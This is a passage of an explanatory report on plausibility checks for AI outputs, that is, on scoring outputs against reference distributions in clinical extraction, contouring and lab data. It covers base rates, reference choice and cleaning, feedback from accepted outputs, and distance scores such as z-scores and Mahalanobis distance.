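# Plausibility scoring of AI outputs against reference distributions

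## What a plausibility check compares, and what it can show

A plausibility check compares an AI system's output with a collection of outputs known or believed to be acceptable. It scores how well the new output fits that collection and flags it for review when the score is too low. Most published tests of such checks come from medicine, scientific prediction and work with language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce new text.

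Suppose a hospital uses a language model to copy laboratory values from doctors' notes into a database. One patient's notes give a potassium level of 6.1 millimoles per litre, which is dangerously high, but the model returns 4.1. Nobody rechecks the note, and the checking software tests only whether 4.1 is a level that patients usually have. It is, so the wrong value goes into the database. If the model had copied the value correctly, the software would have held back 6.1 as suspicious.

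A plausibility check measures how closely an output resembles the reference data, so it can detect an error only if the error makes the output look unusual. A potassium value of 41 stands out when a slipped decimal point has changed it from 4.1, but a value copied from the wrong patient is usually still typical for potassium.

### The four parts of a check

Every check of this kind has a reference distribution, a score, a threshold and an action. The reference distribution is the spread of values or outputs among acceptable cases, estimated from a sample. In the hospital example, it might be the potassium results of past patients, 99 in 100 of which (to continue with invented numbers) lay between 3.0 and 5.8. The plausibility score measures how well a new output fits that spread, and a higher score means a better fit. Many methods report the same information as a distance score, where higher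 means further from the reference. The most familiar distance score is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. The threshold is the score at which the software stops accepting outputs, and here it corresponds to the limits 3.0 and 5.8.

The harm from a needless flag depends on what happens to the flagged value. If a nurse opens the note and checks the value against it, a needless flag wastes a few minutes. If the software deletes the value instead, the database loses the potassium levels of the sickest patients, because those are the levels that look odd.

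The comparison is more precise with a conditional reference, which contains only cases like the one at hand, for example those with the same age group or the same input. Laboratories have long used such references. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, requires laboratories to print limits by age and gender next to each test result. *Establishment and Temporal Validation of Next-Generation Reference Intervals for Routine Hematological Parameters* describes newer intervals whose limits change smoothly with age. The narrowest reference in the hospital would be the patient's own earlier results. If a patient's potassium was 6.0 yesterday, a result of 4.1 today is surprising, even if 4.1 is common among other patients.

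A check can flag a correct output, which is a false alarm, or pass a wrong one, which is a missed error. Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it passes. Both terms come from diagnostic testing for disease. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong before checking.

Suppose the model copies 10,000 potassium values and gets 200 of them wrong, a base rate of 2%. The check flags 60 of the 200 wrong values and 98 of the 9,800 correct ones, so its sensitivity is 30% and its specificity is 99%. Of the 158 flags, 98 are false alarms. Of the 9,842 values that pass, 140 are wrong, so passing the check lowers the chance that a given value is wrong only from 2% to 1.4%.

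Real figures show the same effect. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* reports how well a language model identified patients who had recently lived in a care facility. This task differs from catching errors, but the same arithmetic applies. In one hospital system, 7.5% of the notes mentioned such a stay. The model had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 98%, and 78% of the patients it identified had lived in a facility. At Hopkins, where the base rate was 4.5%, the same instructions gave a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%, and only 40% of the patients identified had lived in a facility. The lower base rate alone would have reduced the figure to about 70%, and the five-point drop in specificity accounts for the rest of the decline.

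### Well formed, plausible, correct

An output is well formed when it has the format the receiving system requires, such as a number in a numeric database field or a code from the official list. It is plausible when it fits the reference distribution, and correct when it agrees with the fact it is supposed to convey. The potassium example, in which the note reads 6.1 throughout, shows that having one of these properties does little to guarantee another.

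| Value returned | Well formed? | Plausible? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6.1 (high)", as text in a number field | no | not scored | yes |
| 41 | yes | no | no |
| 4.1 | yes | yes | no |
| 6.1 | yes | no | yes |

Software can check exactly whether an output has the required form, and language models now do well on this check, but their answers are correct much less often. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from passages of text as JSON, a standard format of named fields. On the text tasks, GPT-5.4's output had the required structure 99.97% of the time, but the whole answer was exactly right 48.6% of the time. The model that did best on individual values got 83.0% of them right.

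In one of their examples, the transcript of a meeting about a new product gives the target market's age as "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". That answer has the right format and is a realistic age band for a target market, so a plausibility check wouldn't catch the error, and finding it requires comparing the answer with the transcript.

This gap is somewhat overstated because Singh and colleagues count a value as wrong unless it matches exactly. "United States" fails where the answer key has "American", so the true share of wrong values must be below the 17% that their best text result implies. They also work for the company behind one of the ranked models, which is a reason for caution about the ranking but less so about the gap, since all 21 models show it. *ExtractBench* (2026), a separate test on PDF documents, found a wider gap. In one subject area, models produced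 valid output 90% of the time, but the content passed only 12.5% of the time.

A check of an output's form can miss errors in its content, as in medical coding. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, GPT-5 read reports of brain-tumour operations and assigned billing codes. Some of its mistakes were codes that do not exist, which a check against the code list catches. About as often, it assigned a real code that did not belong to the operation, which the same check misses.

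Plausibility checks are useful between these two tests, for outputs that are well formed but make no sense. *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes a tool that tests patient data against outside medical evidence, such as how common a disease should be. It found 20 to 43 discrepancies per group of patients in data that had already passed standard syntax checks. The same approach is weak against errors that resemble good data, and language models produce many such errors. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, defines a hallucination as information that appears plausible but is incorrect, unsupported or made up.

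The last row of the table is as important as the third. Correct outputs that fail a plausibility check usually belong to unusual patients, for whom a true value matters most.

The model's task was to copy the note, so if the note was mistaken, a correct copy would be false about the patient. Answer keys can also contain mistakes. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model disagreed with the routinely collected value in 8.6% of test cases. When people reviewed the routine data by hand, about 7.5% of it did not match their findings. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore have been errors in the key.

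### Checks on the input, and the model's own confidence

The hospital could examine the note instead of the number. If the model was trained on typed English notes and now receives a blurred scan, the hospital has reason to doubt the output before the model produces it. Checking whether a case resembles the training data is usually called out-of-distribution detection.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates monitors that act before the model starts to process a case from those that act afterward. Its example is a vision system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Before the model runs, one monitor verifies that the aircraft is inside the approach path the system was designed for, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and within set angles. A second measures the brightness, saturation,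 entropy and amount of edges in the image, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. This second monitor has all four parts of a plausibility check, with a reference distribution made up of inputs. Monitors that act after the model has started use its internal activity or its output. Some of them test whether the box the model draws around an object has a sensible position and proportions, which is also a plausibility check in the sense used here.

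A model often answers correctly even when its input is unusual. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs until an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A check that rejected every brightened image would have rejected about four correct answers for each wrong one.

They then examined the opposite failure, wrong answers on familiar inputs. They knew which test images came from outside the training distribution, so they could simulate a perfect input check and count the classifier errors it missed. In the 18 experiments where the outside images showed things the classifier had no category for, the check caught a median of less than 93% of errors. Even this figure overstates how well an input check works. The classifier gets every such image wrong and the check catches them all, so including more of them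 in the test raises the figure. Where unfamiliar inputs are rare, errors on familiar ones make up more of the total, and an input check misses all of those.

A model's stated confidence is also different from a plausibility score. It may be a probability attached to an answer or a statement of certainty in the model's output. Either way, it comes from the system being checked and involves no comparison with outputs from acceptable cases. Dario and colleagues accordingly list methods that use confidence scores separately from those that test whether predictions are coherent.

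Filtering by a model's confidence can also fail in both directions, keeping wrong answers and discarding right ones. *Converting unstructured cardiac catheterization and echocardiography reports into structured data* evaluates BioClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, with a cut-off that discarded answers below a probability of 0.1. On heart-ultrasound reports, the model still returned 13 values that were completely different from the human annotation and 38 values for items the reports never mentioned. The cut-off also discarded 20 values that agreed with the annotation.

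### Where the practice comes from

Laboratory medicine has compared single numbers with reference groups for decades. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* reports that before the 1960s, each laboratory made its own "normal range" from a poorly defined group of people. The term was ambiguous, because "normal" could mean healthy, common, or following the bell-shaped statistical curve. *Hematological Reference Intervals for Healthy Iranian Blood Donors* credits the concept of reference values to Saris and Gräsbeck in 1969. According to Solberg and Stamm (1991) in *IFCC recommendation*, the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry created an expert panel a year later to settle the terms and procedures. The modern term "reference interval" has a narrower meaning than "normal range", since it only locates a result relative to a stated group, usually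 of healthy people.

When a potassium result of 6.1 falls outside the reference interval, a laboratory assumes the number is correct and suspects disease. A plausibility check uses the same comparison to flag numbers that may be wrong.

Manufacturing has used a similar check since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the control chart. A factory plots a measurement from successive products between two limits. It calculates these limits from measurements taken while the process runs steadily, typically setting them three standard deviations either side of the average. When a point falls outside the limits, someone looks for a cause. The limits don't depend on the size the customer ordered, so a machine can consistently make parts of the wrong size and stay within them.

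The current use of "plausibility" comes mostly from research on health records. *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework* (Kahn et al., 2016) merged the field's competing vocabularies into three categories: conformance, completeness and plausibility. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, an online guide for researchers, conformance is whether the format adheres to the underlying model, completeness is whether values are present where expected, and plausibility is whether those values make sense. The framework has no separate category for correctness. Its closest equivalent applies to all three categories and distinguishes verification, which relies on an organisation's own data, from validation, which needs an accepted gold standard. In its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) now recommends this terminology for AI systems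 that retrieve information from records.

### Why use a check that cannot establish correctness

Often no gold standard exists. *Applying an Electronic Health Records Data Quality Framework Across Service Sectors*, which applies Kahn's categories to juvenile justice, points out that administrative records are typically the only documentation of the information they contain. In that case, inconsistencies within the database are the best evidence available.

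In other settings the answer exists but costs too much to look up for every case. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*, by Ward, Qian and colleagues, describes how Flatiron Health, which supplies cancer data to researchers, used language models to extract the histories of 373,524 patients. Each test set for the comparison with human readers held between 349 and 500 patients, so even the largest covered only about one patient in 750. A plausibility check doesn't need the correct answer for the case it is checking, so it can run on all the other patients.

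Flatiron combines plausibility checks with comparison against expert readers and attempts to reproduce results from trusted data, using a framework that Estevez, Singh and colleagues set out in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (2025). In *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (2025), Estevez concedes that data can come close to the experts' accuracy, show no obvious inconsistencies, and still give the wrong answer to a particular research question. The concession is somewhat more credible because Flatiron sells data.

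Sometimes researchers can check little besides plausibility. Zhang, Raftery and colleagues (2026), in *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, studied how long patients with chronic hives wait for a diagnosis. They used symptom mentions from a commercial database, whose owner had extracted them from doctors' notes with proprietary software, and they could not compare the software's output with the charts. They validated their model of the patients' progress by checking whether it was internally consistent and whether its timelines were clinically plausible given published studies. Including the extracted symptoms lengthened the average time from first symptom to diagnosis from 157 days to 570. Some of the early mentions may record the first hives, but others may record an unrelated itch, because the search terms included rash and itching in general. A delay of 570 days could come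 from either.

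## Choosing and cleaning the reference distribution

A potassium level of 6.1 is rare among healthy volunteers but less so on a kidney ward, so the same check may flag it or pass it depending on whose results make up the reference.

### Whose outputs go in

If instruments measure a quantity, past measurements can serve as the reference. Laboratory reference intervals are already available, but they deliberately exclude ill people. *Community based hematological reference intervals among apparently healthy adolescents aged 12-17 years* reports that in large African studies about 30% of apparently healthy people did not qualify, so its researchers enrolled 344 adolescents to be sure of 240 who qualified. A check on hospital records needs ill patients in its reference, or it will flag their correct values. A published interval also covers only the middle 95% of healthy people, so a check that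 used it as a threshold would flag one in twenty correct values even among the healthy.

When no instrument can measure the right answer, experts must supply the reference. In radiotherapy, staff outline organs on a CT scan so that they can limit the radiation each one receives. AI programs now draft many of these outlines, called contours. For a contour check at the Mayo Clinic, Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours*, collected the contours of 490 patients with head and neck cancer. Physicians, physicists and treatment planners had reviewed and edited these contours, which covered up to 42 organs per patient and numbered as many as 20,000. Some came from patients who had already had surgery, whose anatomy is unusual but real.

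The easiest reference data to collect is the AI system's own earlier output that a person accepted, because it accumulates with no extra work. Some of it is wrong, though, because people sometimes accept wrong outputs.

### Which cases to group together

Suppose a program measures liver volume on scans and returns 600 mL for an adult. If the mean for adults is 1,500 mL and the standard deviation is 250 mL (both numbers are invented), the result is 3.6 standard deviations below the mean. A check with a limit of three standard deviations flags it.

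If the reference also includes an equal number of children, with a mean of 700 mL and the same standard deviation, the pooled mean is 1,100 mL. The pooled standard deviation is about 472 mL, because it includes the gap between the two groups as well as the variation within each. The adult's 600 mL is then only 1.1 standard deviations below the mean and passes. A child's volume of 1,500 mL would also pass, although it is 3.2 standard deviations above the children's mean.

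A reference can distort scores even when the method adjusts for age. In *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling*, Elleaume, Vieira and colleagues (2026) studied a method that scores people's brain measurements against an estimated normal range for their age. They drew references of different sizes and age mixes from 692 healthy people, then compared the resulting scores with those from all 692. References with too many younger people had too few older people to estimate the age adjustment well, so older people's brains looked more shrunken than they did against the full group. The method also flagged more brain regions, with the largest increase in patients with Alzheimer's disease.

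Sex imbalance mattered much less. Even a reference with ten women for each man, or the reverse, had almost no effect on the number of flagged regions. The harm from an imbalance depends on how strongly the measurement varies with that characteristic, so it has to be tested for each measurement.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to when a group needs its own reference. In *Genotype-specific reference interval of haptoglobin tests in a Chinese population*, women had slightly more of the blood protein haptoglobin than men (0.92 against 0.83 grams per litre). The difference was highly significant in a sample of 1,195 people, but it was only about a fifth of the standard deviation within each sex, so separate limits would have flagged nearly the same people. The researchers applied a stricter test, designed for deciding whether to separate groups, and kept one interval for both sexes.

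Splitting also leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes the limits less precise. If a clinic divides 490 patients by sex and into five age bands, the average group has 49. *Reference intervals for hemoglobin and mean corpuscular volume*, a study of Canadian children, reports a 90% confidence interval of 100.4 to 103.0 for the lower haemoglobin limit in 360 girls in their first year. For the 62 youngest girls, the interval was 99.2 to 105.0, more than twice as wide. Girls and boys had similar values, so the researchers combined them to recover some of the lost precision.

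A reference that models age as a smooth curve avoids some of this problem, because data from children of neighbouring ages help set the limits at each age. Another option is a measurement that does not depend on the group. *Performance analysis and knowledge-based quality assurance of critical organ auto-segmentation* describes a contour check for children that compares the distribution of CT brightness values inside an organ, whatever the organ's size. One reference of 80 patients could therefore serve children of very different sizes. However, this check is likely to miss a contour that covers only half of a uniform organ, because the brightness distribution in that half is much the same as in the whole organ.

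### How many cases to collect

Laboratories usually require at least 120 people to establish a reference interval. *Assay performance verification and reference interval establishment for PIVKA-II* cites this figure from the guidelines of the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, an American standards body, and applies it to each subgroup. If men and women need separate intervals, the minimum becomes 240, as *Normal Laboratory Reference Intervals among Healthy Adults* explains.

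The minimum of 120 people applies to limits at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. With 120 people, only three values lie beyond each limit, so the estimates are rough. *Establishment and Application of a Quantitative Lipemia Index as a Novel Indicator* used 126 donors to set limits for an index of fat in blood samples. The upper limit was 0.240, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.210 to 0.258, which is about a third as wide as the whole reference interval.

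Plausibility checks often need wider limits than those that flag one correct output in twenty. Only three of 300 cases lie above the 99th percentile. If a clinic sets its limit at the third-highest of 300 acceptable values, about 1% of later correct outputs will exceed it on average, but the share depends heavily on which 300 cases the clinic collected. In nine out of ten such samples, the true share would lie between about 0.3% and 2.1%, or about 30 to 210 false alarms per 10,000 correct outputs.

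A builder with fewer cases can assume that the values follow a standard curve, such as the bell curve, and calculate the outer limits from the mean and standard deviation. This method uses every case instead of only the most extreme ones. However, the limits are only as accurate as the assumed curve, and a small sample has too few extreme values to test the curve's tails well.

Hui, Nourzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Quality assurance tool for organ at risk delineation in radiation therapy*, took this approach with contours from 73 patients who had chest scans. A sample of that size has, on average, fewer than one value beyond the 99th percentile. Their tool compared the volume-based features of each new contour with the reference and warned of unusual combinations. It found 94% of the errors the researchers had deliberately put into manually drawn contours. Across all the test sets, which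 also included automatic contours, it found 85% of major errors but only 37% of minor ones.

Three experts then used the tool. Their detection rate rose from 78% to 87% for major errors and from 61% to 68% for minor errors, though the second gain could easily be chance. They had reviewed the same contours without the tool a week earlier, so some of the improvement may come from seeing them twice. Still, the results suggest that a small reference can help catch major errors. *A framework for automated contour quality assurance in radiation therapy* describes a pilot with an even smaller reference, drawn from 29 treatment plans.

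Brain scan studies seem to conflict on the minimum size of a reference group. *Normal cohorts in automated brain atrophy estimation* concludes that 15 healthy people are enough for consistent scores, because adding more makes little difference to the variation in z-scores. It acknowledges that any such cut-off is partly arbitrary. Elleaume and colleagues found that their models needed about 200 people for a stable fit and gained little after 300.

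Much of the disagreement arises because the numbers serve different purposes. In the experiments by Elleaume and colleagues, a reference of about 15 people was enough to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people as well as the full reference did. Individual flags were much less stable. The full reference flagged 30.5% of the patients as having an abnormally small left hippocampus, a region that Alzheimer's disease damages early, while one reference of 25 people flagged only 8.4%. For the left amygdala, a neighbouring region, one reference of 50 people flagged 41.3%, compared with 28.1% for the full reference. Each smaller reference was a single draw, and other draws would give different figures. This instability matters for plausibility checks because they also judge one case at a time.

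A clinic with few cases can borrow a large reference and adjust it. Elleaume and colleagues trained a model on 42,747 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and then adapted it to local scans. The adapted model fitted about as well with 50 local people as a purely local model did with 200. Some adjustment was essential because UK Biobank's measurements of cortical thickness were higher than the local ones at every age, probably because of differences in scanning.

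However, a good average fit did not guarantee the same flags. After adaptation to all 692 local people, the borrowed model flagged the left hippocampus in 17.4% of patients, compared with 30.5% for the local model. The adaptation corrected the average but left the spread as it was in UK Biobank, which may explain the difference. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth, since the local model was only a benchmark.

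### Removing wrong entries

Suppose 99 entries have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is 130. The hundredth entry should also be 100, but someone recorded it in a unit ten times smaller, so it reads 1,000. The mean rises only to 109, but the standard deviation jumps to about 90 because its calculation squares each entry's distance from the mean. The upper limit rises to about 379. The check would still flag another 1,000, but it would pass a value of 300, which is 20 of the original standard deviations above the original mean. The lower limit falls below zero, so the check can no longer flag a positive value as too low.

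A wrong entry is also harder to detect because it enlarges the standard deviation used to judge it. In a group of ten, no entry can be more than three standard deviations from the group's mean, however extreme its value, which is another disadvantage of narrow groups.

The usual remedy is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation. The median is the middle value when the entries are in order. To get the median absolute deviation, one takes each entry's distance from the median, ignoring whether it is above or below, and finds the median of those distances:

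median absolute deviation = median of |entry − median of all entries|

The entry of 1,000 now counts as one high value among a hundred, and an entry of a million would have the same effect. For a bell curve, the standard deviation is 1.48 times the median absolute deviation. If the 99 good entries follow a bell curve, the upper limit stays close to 130 with or without the bad entry.

The method works as long as fewer than half the entries are wrong. It fails when more than half are identical, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and every other value appears infinitely far from the median. This would happen with a count of the separate pieces in each contour, since nearly every count is one.

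The cutoff for removing outlying entries is a matter of judgement. *Brain morphology normative modelling platform for abnormality and centile estimation* flagged measurements more than five median absolute deviations from its model's prediction, or about 3.4 standard deviations on a bell curve, and its researchers also inspected plots. Brooks and colleagues removed training contours only beyond twelve.

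Strict rules for removing outliers risk discarding good data. The study of fat in blood samples removed any value outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times that half's width. This removed 6 of 132 samples (4.55%), which the researchers describe as the expected rate. If the data followed a bell curve, the rule should remove less than 1%, or about one sample, so some of the six may have been correct values from a lopsided distribution.

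Cleaning also has to account for groups. A search for outliers among adults and children together would miss an adult liver entry of 600 mL, for the same reason that the entry passes the pooled check. *Establishment of reference intervals for 41 serum biochemical analytes*, a study of Chinese children, first screened all ages together and then looked within each age group for outliers that the first search could have missed.

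*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured how wrong entries and careless cleaning affect a check. The researchers used ordinary photographs as acceptable cases and images from six other collections as outliers, and mixed some outliers into the reference. The check was meant to flag 1% of acceptable images. The table gives averages over the six collections, with detection relative to the uncleaned reference.

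| Outliers in the reference | False alarms, uncleaned | False alarms after automatic trimming | Outliers detected, perfectly clean reference | Outliers detected after review of 50 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.17 times as many | 1.17 times as many |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.55 times as many | 1.52 times as many |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 1.96 times as many | 1.79 times as many |

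With 5% contamination, the uncleaned check found only about half as many outliers as it would have with a clean reference. Its low false-alarm rate could make it look better than intended. Automatic trimming removed the most extreme 1%, 3% or 5% of entries, matching the known contamination, but it discarded acceptable images along with the outliers, which raised false alarms above the target. Having someone label the 50 most extreme entries and removing only the real outliers worked better. It recovered most of the lost detection and kept false alarms at or below 1%.

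This works because most of the outliers had extreme scores. A reviewer who checks only extreme scores won't find a potassium value copied from the wrong patient. One such entry has little effect on the limits because it lies among the correct values, but many similar errors can shift the reference distribution towards the erroneous values.

### Renewing the reference, and the feedback from accepted outputs

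References go out of date as patients, equipment and working practices change. *Verification of harmonized reference intervals in Croatia* describes how laboratories test an existing interval. They take samples from 20 suitable healthy people and keep the interval if at least 18 results fall inside it. If fewer do, they repeat the test with another 20 people.

The test is lenient. An interval that should contain 95% of healthy people but now contains only 80% would pass about 37% of the time, counting the second attempt. The test also cannot detect an interval that is too wide, since all 20 results would fall inside it. Excess width is the more dangerous fault for a plausibility check, because a wide interval lets more errors through.

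A reference can also become outdated when clinics adopt or update AI software. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* describes a clinic where people drew the contours by hand until May 2018, then edited drafts from one AI system until November 2024, and now edit drafts from its successor. Ten years of that clinic's approved contours would combine all three kinds. An audit elsewhere, *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, found that vendor updates and changes in local practice both affected how much staff edited the software's contours. After the first two months, staff left about 40% of contours unchanged.

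Approved outputs can keep much of their original error. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) gave 13 physicians in Essen computer-generated contours of the area to treat in bladder cancer to correct. The physicians did not know which algorithm had produced each contour. The researchers compared the contours at places where two algorithms differed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks showed the true boundary. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the contour that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. On average, 70% of the original deviation remained. The most effective physician left 43%, and at least one left essentially all of it.

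Suppose an algorithm consistently draws a boundary 5 mm too far inward, and physicians leave 70% of that error in the contours they approve. The approved contours will then be 3.5 mm too far inward on average, and a reference distribution built from them will be centered on that position. Suppose also that the approved contours vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 mm, about the scatter that Guberina and colleagues found. A correct boundary is then 1.75 standard deviations from the reference mean, while the algorithm's uncorrected boundary is only 0.75 away, so the wrong contour scores better than the correct one.

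The 70% figure comes from one hospital and from places chosen because the algorithms disagreed. But along the rest of the contours, where the two algorithms typically differed by less than 2 mm, about 75% of the difference between them also remained after correction. Under-correction therefore does not seem limited to the places chosen for disagreement.

Feedback from AI outputs into the reference can also make it too narrow. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, physicians agreed with each other more closely when they adjusted AI contours than when they drew their own. If the reference contains only adjusted contours, a check may flag a correct hand-drawn one because it differs from the AI's style.

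Closer agreement with the AI can be an improvement. Staff in the audit said they edited less because their practice had become more standardised and they had stopped making changes with no clinical effect. Another possible explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. *ESR Essentials*, guidance for European radiologists, advises clinics to suspect automation bias when agreement with the same AI model rises while time spent on corrections falls. That pattern fits both explanations, so to tell them apart, a clinic would need experts who have not seen the AI's version to draw some contours from scratch.

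He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme version of the feedback in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a language model on real radiology reports, used it to generate new ones, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, and repeated the process. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 distinct words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the sampled reports. A true report of a fracture would look implausible against a reference made of such reports.

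The experiment differs from hospital practice because no person reviewed the reports and no new human text entered the loop. Some of the preprint's figures are also hard to reconcile. In a separate experiment on chest X-rays, the last model reportedly classed 95% of images as normal and found a collapsed lung in 95% of them. The loss of variety is more credible because it appeared in both reports and synthetic images.

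He and colleagues also tried to slow the decline by mixing real data back in and filtering out poor synthetic examples. This helped with images, but the results for text were weak. When a quarter of the training data was real, filtering left the model with a vocabulary of 93 words instead of 43. Filtering only selects from existing reports, so it cannot restore a rare finding that none of them mentions. Restoring it requires the original human reports, which a hospital can find only if it has recorded which entries came from AI. According to He and colleagues, 31.5% of US hospitals were using generative AI in clinical work by 2024.

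## Scoring outputs described by a few measurements

An organ contour has thousands of points, so most checks reduce it to a few measurements, such as volume, length and position, and score those. The same scores work for any short list of numbers, including laboratory values. All the scores below are distance scores, so higher is worse.

### Z-scores and Mahalanobis distance

For a single measurement, the usual choice is the z-score:

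z = |x − mean| / standard deviation

If the reference values follow a bell curve, 0.27% of correct values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the reference values have a long tail on the high side, a limit of three standard deviations flags too many high values and hardly any low ones.

With several measurements, the simplest method is to calculate every z-score and keep the largest. The limit then has to rise, because each extra measurement gives a correct output another chance to look odd. With 20 unrelated measurements, about 5% of correct outputs have at least one z-score above three. Raising the limit to about 3.8 brings that back down to 0.27%.

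The largest z-score can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose a program outlines both kidneys on CT scans. In an invented reference, left and right kidneys each have a mean volume of 160 mL and a standard deviation of 30 mL. The correlation between them is 0.9, so a person with one large kidney almost always has two. The program returns 205 mL for the left kidney and 115 mL for the right. These values are 1.5 standard deviations above and below the mean, so both pass, but hardly anyone in the reference has kidneys that differ by 90 mL.

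The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of measurements and μ the list of reference means. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For two measurements with correlation r, keeping the signs of the z-scores, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

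With z-scores of +1.5 and −1.5, the numerator is 2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25 = 8.55 and the denominator is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so D² is 45. If the two volumes follow a joint bell curve, only 0.1% of correct outputs have a D² above 13.8, and the check flags this one. If the program returns 205 mL for both kidneys, the middle term changes sign, D² drops to 2.4, and the output passes, even if the patient's kidneys are really 160 mL each.

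An ordinary z-score for the difference in volume between the two kidneys gives the same answer more simply. That difference has a standard deviation of 13.4 mL in this reference, so a difference of 90 mL has a z-score of 6.7, and 6.7 squared is 45. A developer who thought of measuring the difference could have caught the error this way. The Mahalanobis distance is most useful when nobody knows in advance which combinations of measurements matter.

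Adding measurements can make the score worse at detecting errors. Volumes of 190 and 130 mL give a D² of 20, which is above the limit of 13.8 for two measurements. Suppose the developer adds 18 unrelated measurements, and the output is ordinary in all of them. Each adds about 1 to D², bringing it to about 38. The limit for 20 measurements is 45.3, so the output now passes with the same error.

More measurements also need more reference cases. Twenty measurements require estimating 210 variances and covariances, and if there are fewer cases than measurements, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula fails. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) had only 30 prostate scans from their reference hospital. They discarded shape measurements with extreme tails, then removed correlated ones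 until no pair had a correlation above 0.90, which left 6 of 14. They also applied shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler pattern so that chance correlations count for less.

Removing correlated measurements can make the check miss errors. With a stricter limit, such as 0.7, a developer would keep only one of the two kidney volumes, and the check could no longer detect the mismatch.

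### Nearest neighbours, densities and autoencoders

The Mahalanobis distance works well when the reference cases form a single cloud around the mean. Suppose 20 of 400 reference patients have only one kidney, of about 220 mL, and half of them lack the left and half the right. These entries are correct, so cleaning should not remove them. But they lower the correlation from 0.9 to about 0.2, and D² for the output of 205 and 115 mL falls from 45 to about 3. That wrong output then passes, and a correct output for another patient with one kidney is flagged because it scores about 21.

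A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem because it makes no use of the mean:

score = distance from x to its k-th closest reference case

The developer usually divides each measurement by its standard deviation first, so the choice of units has no effect. In the example, the output of 205 and 115 mL would typically be more than 30 mL from even the closest reference patient, while a new patient with one kidney would have several close neighbours. If k is 1, a single wrong entry in the reference lets similar errors through. A larger k prevents this but flags correct outputs from any group with fewer than k members. The score also becomes less useful with dozens of measurements, many of them irrelevant, because most cases are then about equally far apart.

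A density score estimates how thickly the reference cases are packed around the new output:

score = −log p(x)

One way to estimate p is to place a small bell curve on every reference case and average their heights at x. Curves that are too narrow leave gaps where most new outputs fall, and curves that are too wide merge separate groups. If the developer instead fits one joint bell curve to all the data, the score equals D²/2 plus a constant, so it ranks outputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does.

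An isolation forest also identifies cases in sparsely populated regions, but without calculating a density. It splits the reference cases at random values of random measurements until each case is alone, and repeats this many times. Unusual cases need fewer splits. In *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts*, Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration used this method to find AI-generated mammograms with impossible shapes. They measured how sharply the breast's outline turns along its length and fitted the forest to real patients' mammograms. Three imaging scientists then examined the generated images without relying on the score. On average they flagged 66% of the most anomalous images in one synthetic collection and 68% in the other, about 1.5 to 2 times the rate for the least anomalous images.

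The last method, an autoencoder, is a neural network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted middle layer. Its score is the reconstruction error:

score = average of (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here x̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of measurement i. The method depends on the network reproducing acceptable outputs well and all others badly, but nothing guarantees that it will reproduce the others badly. The simplest autoencoder for the original two-kidney reference is a linear one with a single number in the middle. It would store the average of the two volumes and return that average for both kidneys. It turns 205 and 115 into 160 and 160, a suspicious error of 45 mL per kidney. But it reproduces 400 and 400 perfectly, although both kidneys are eight standard deviations above the mean.

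The table applies three of the scores to the original reference. Each limit would flag about 0.1% of correct outputs.

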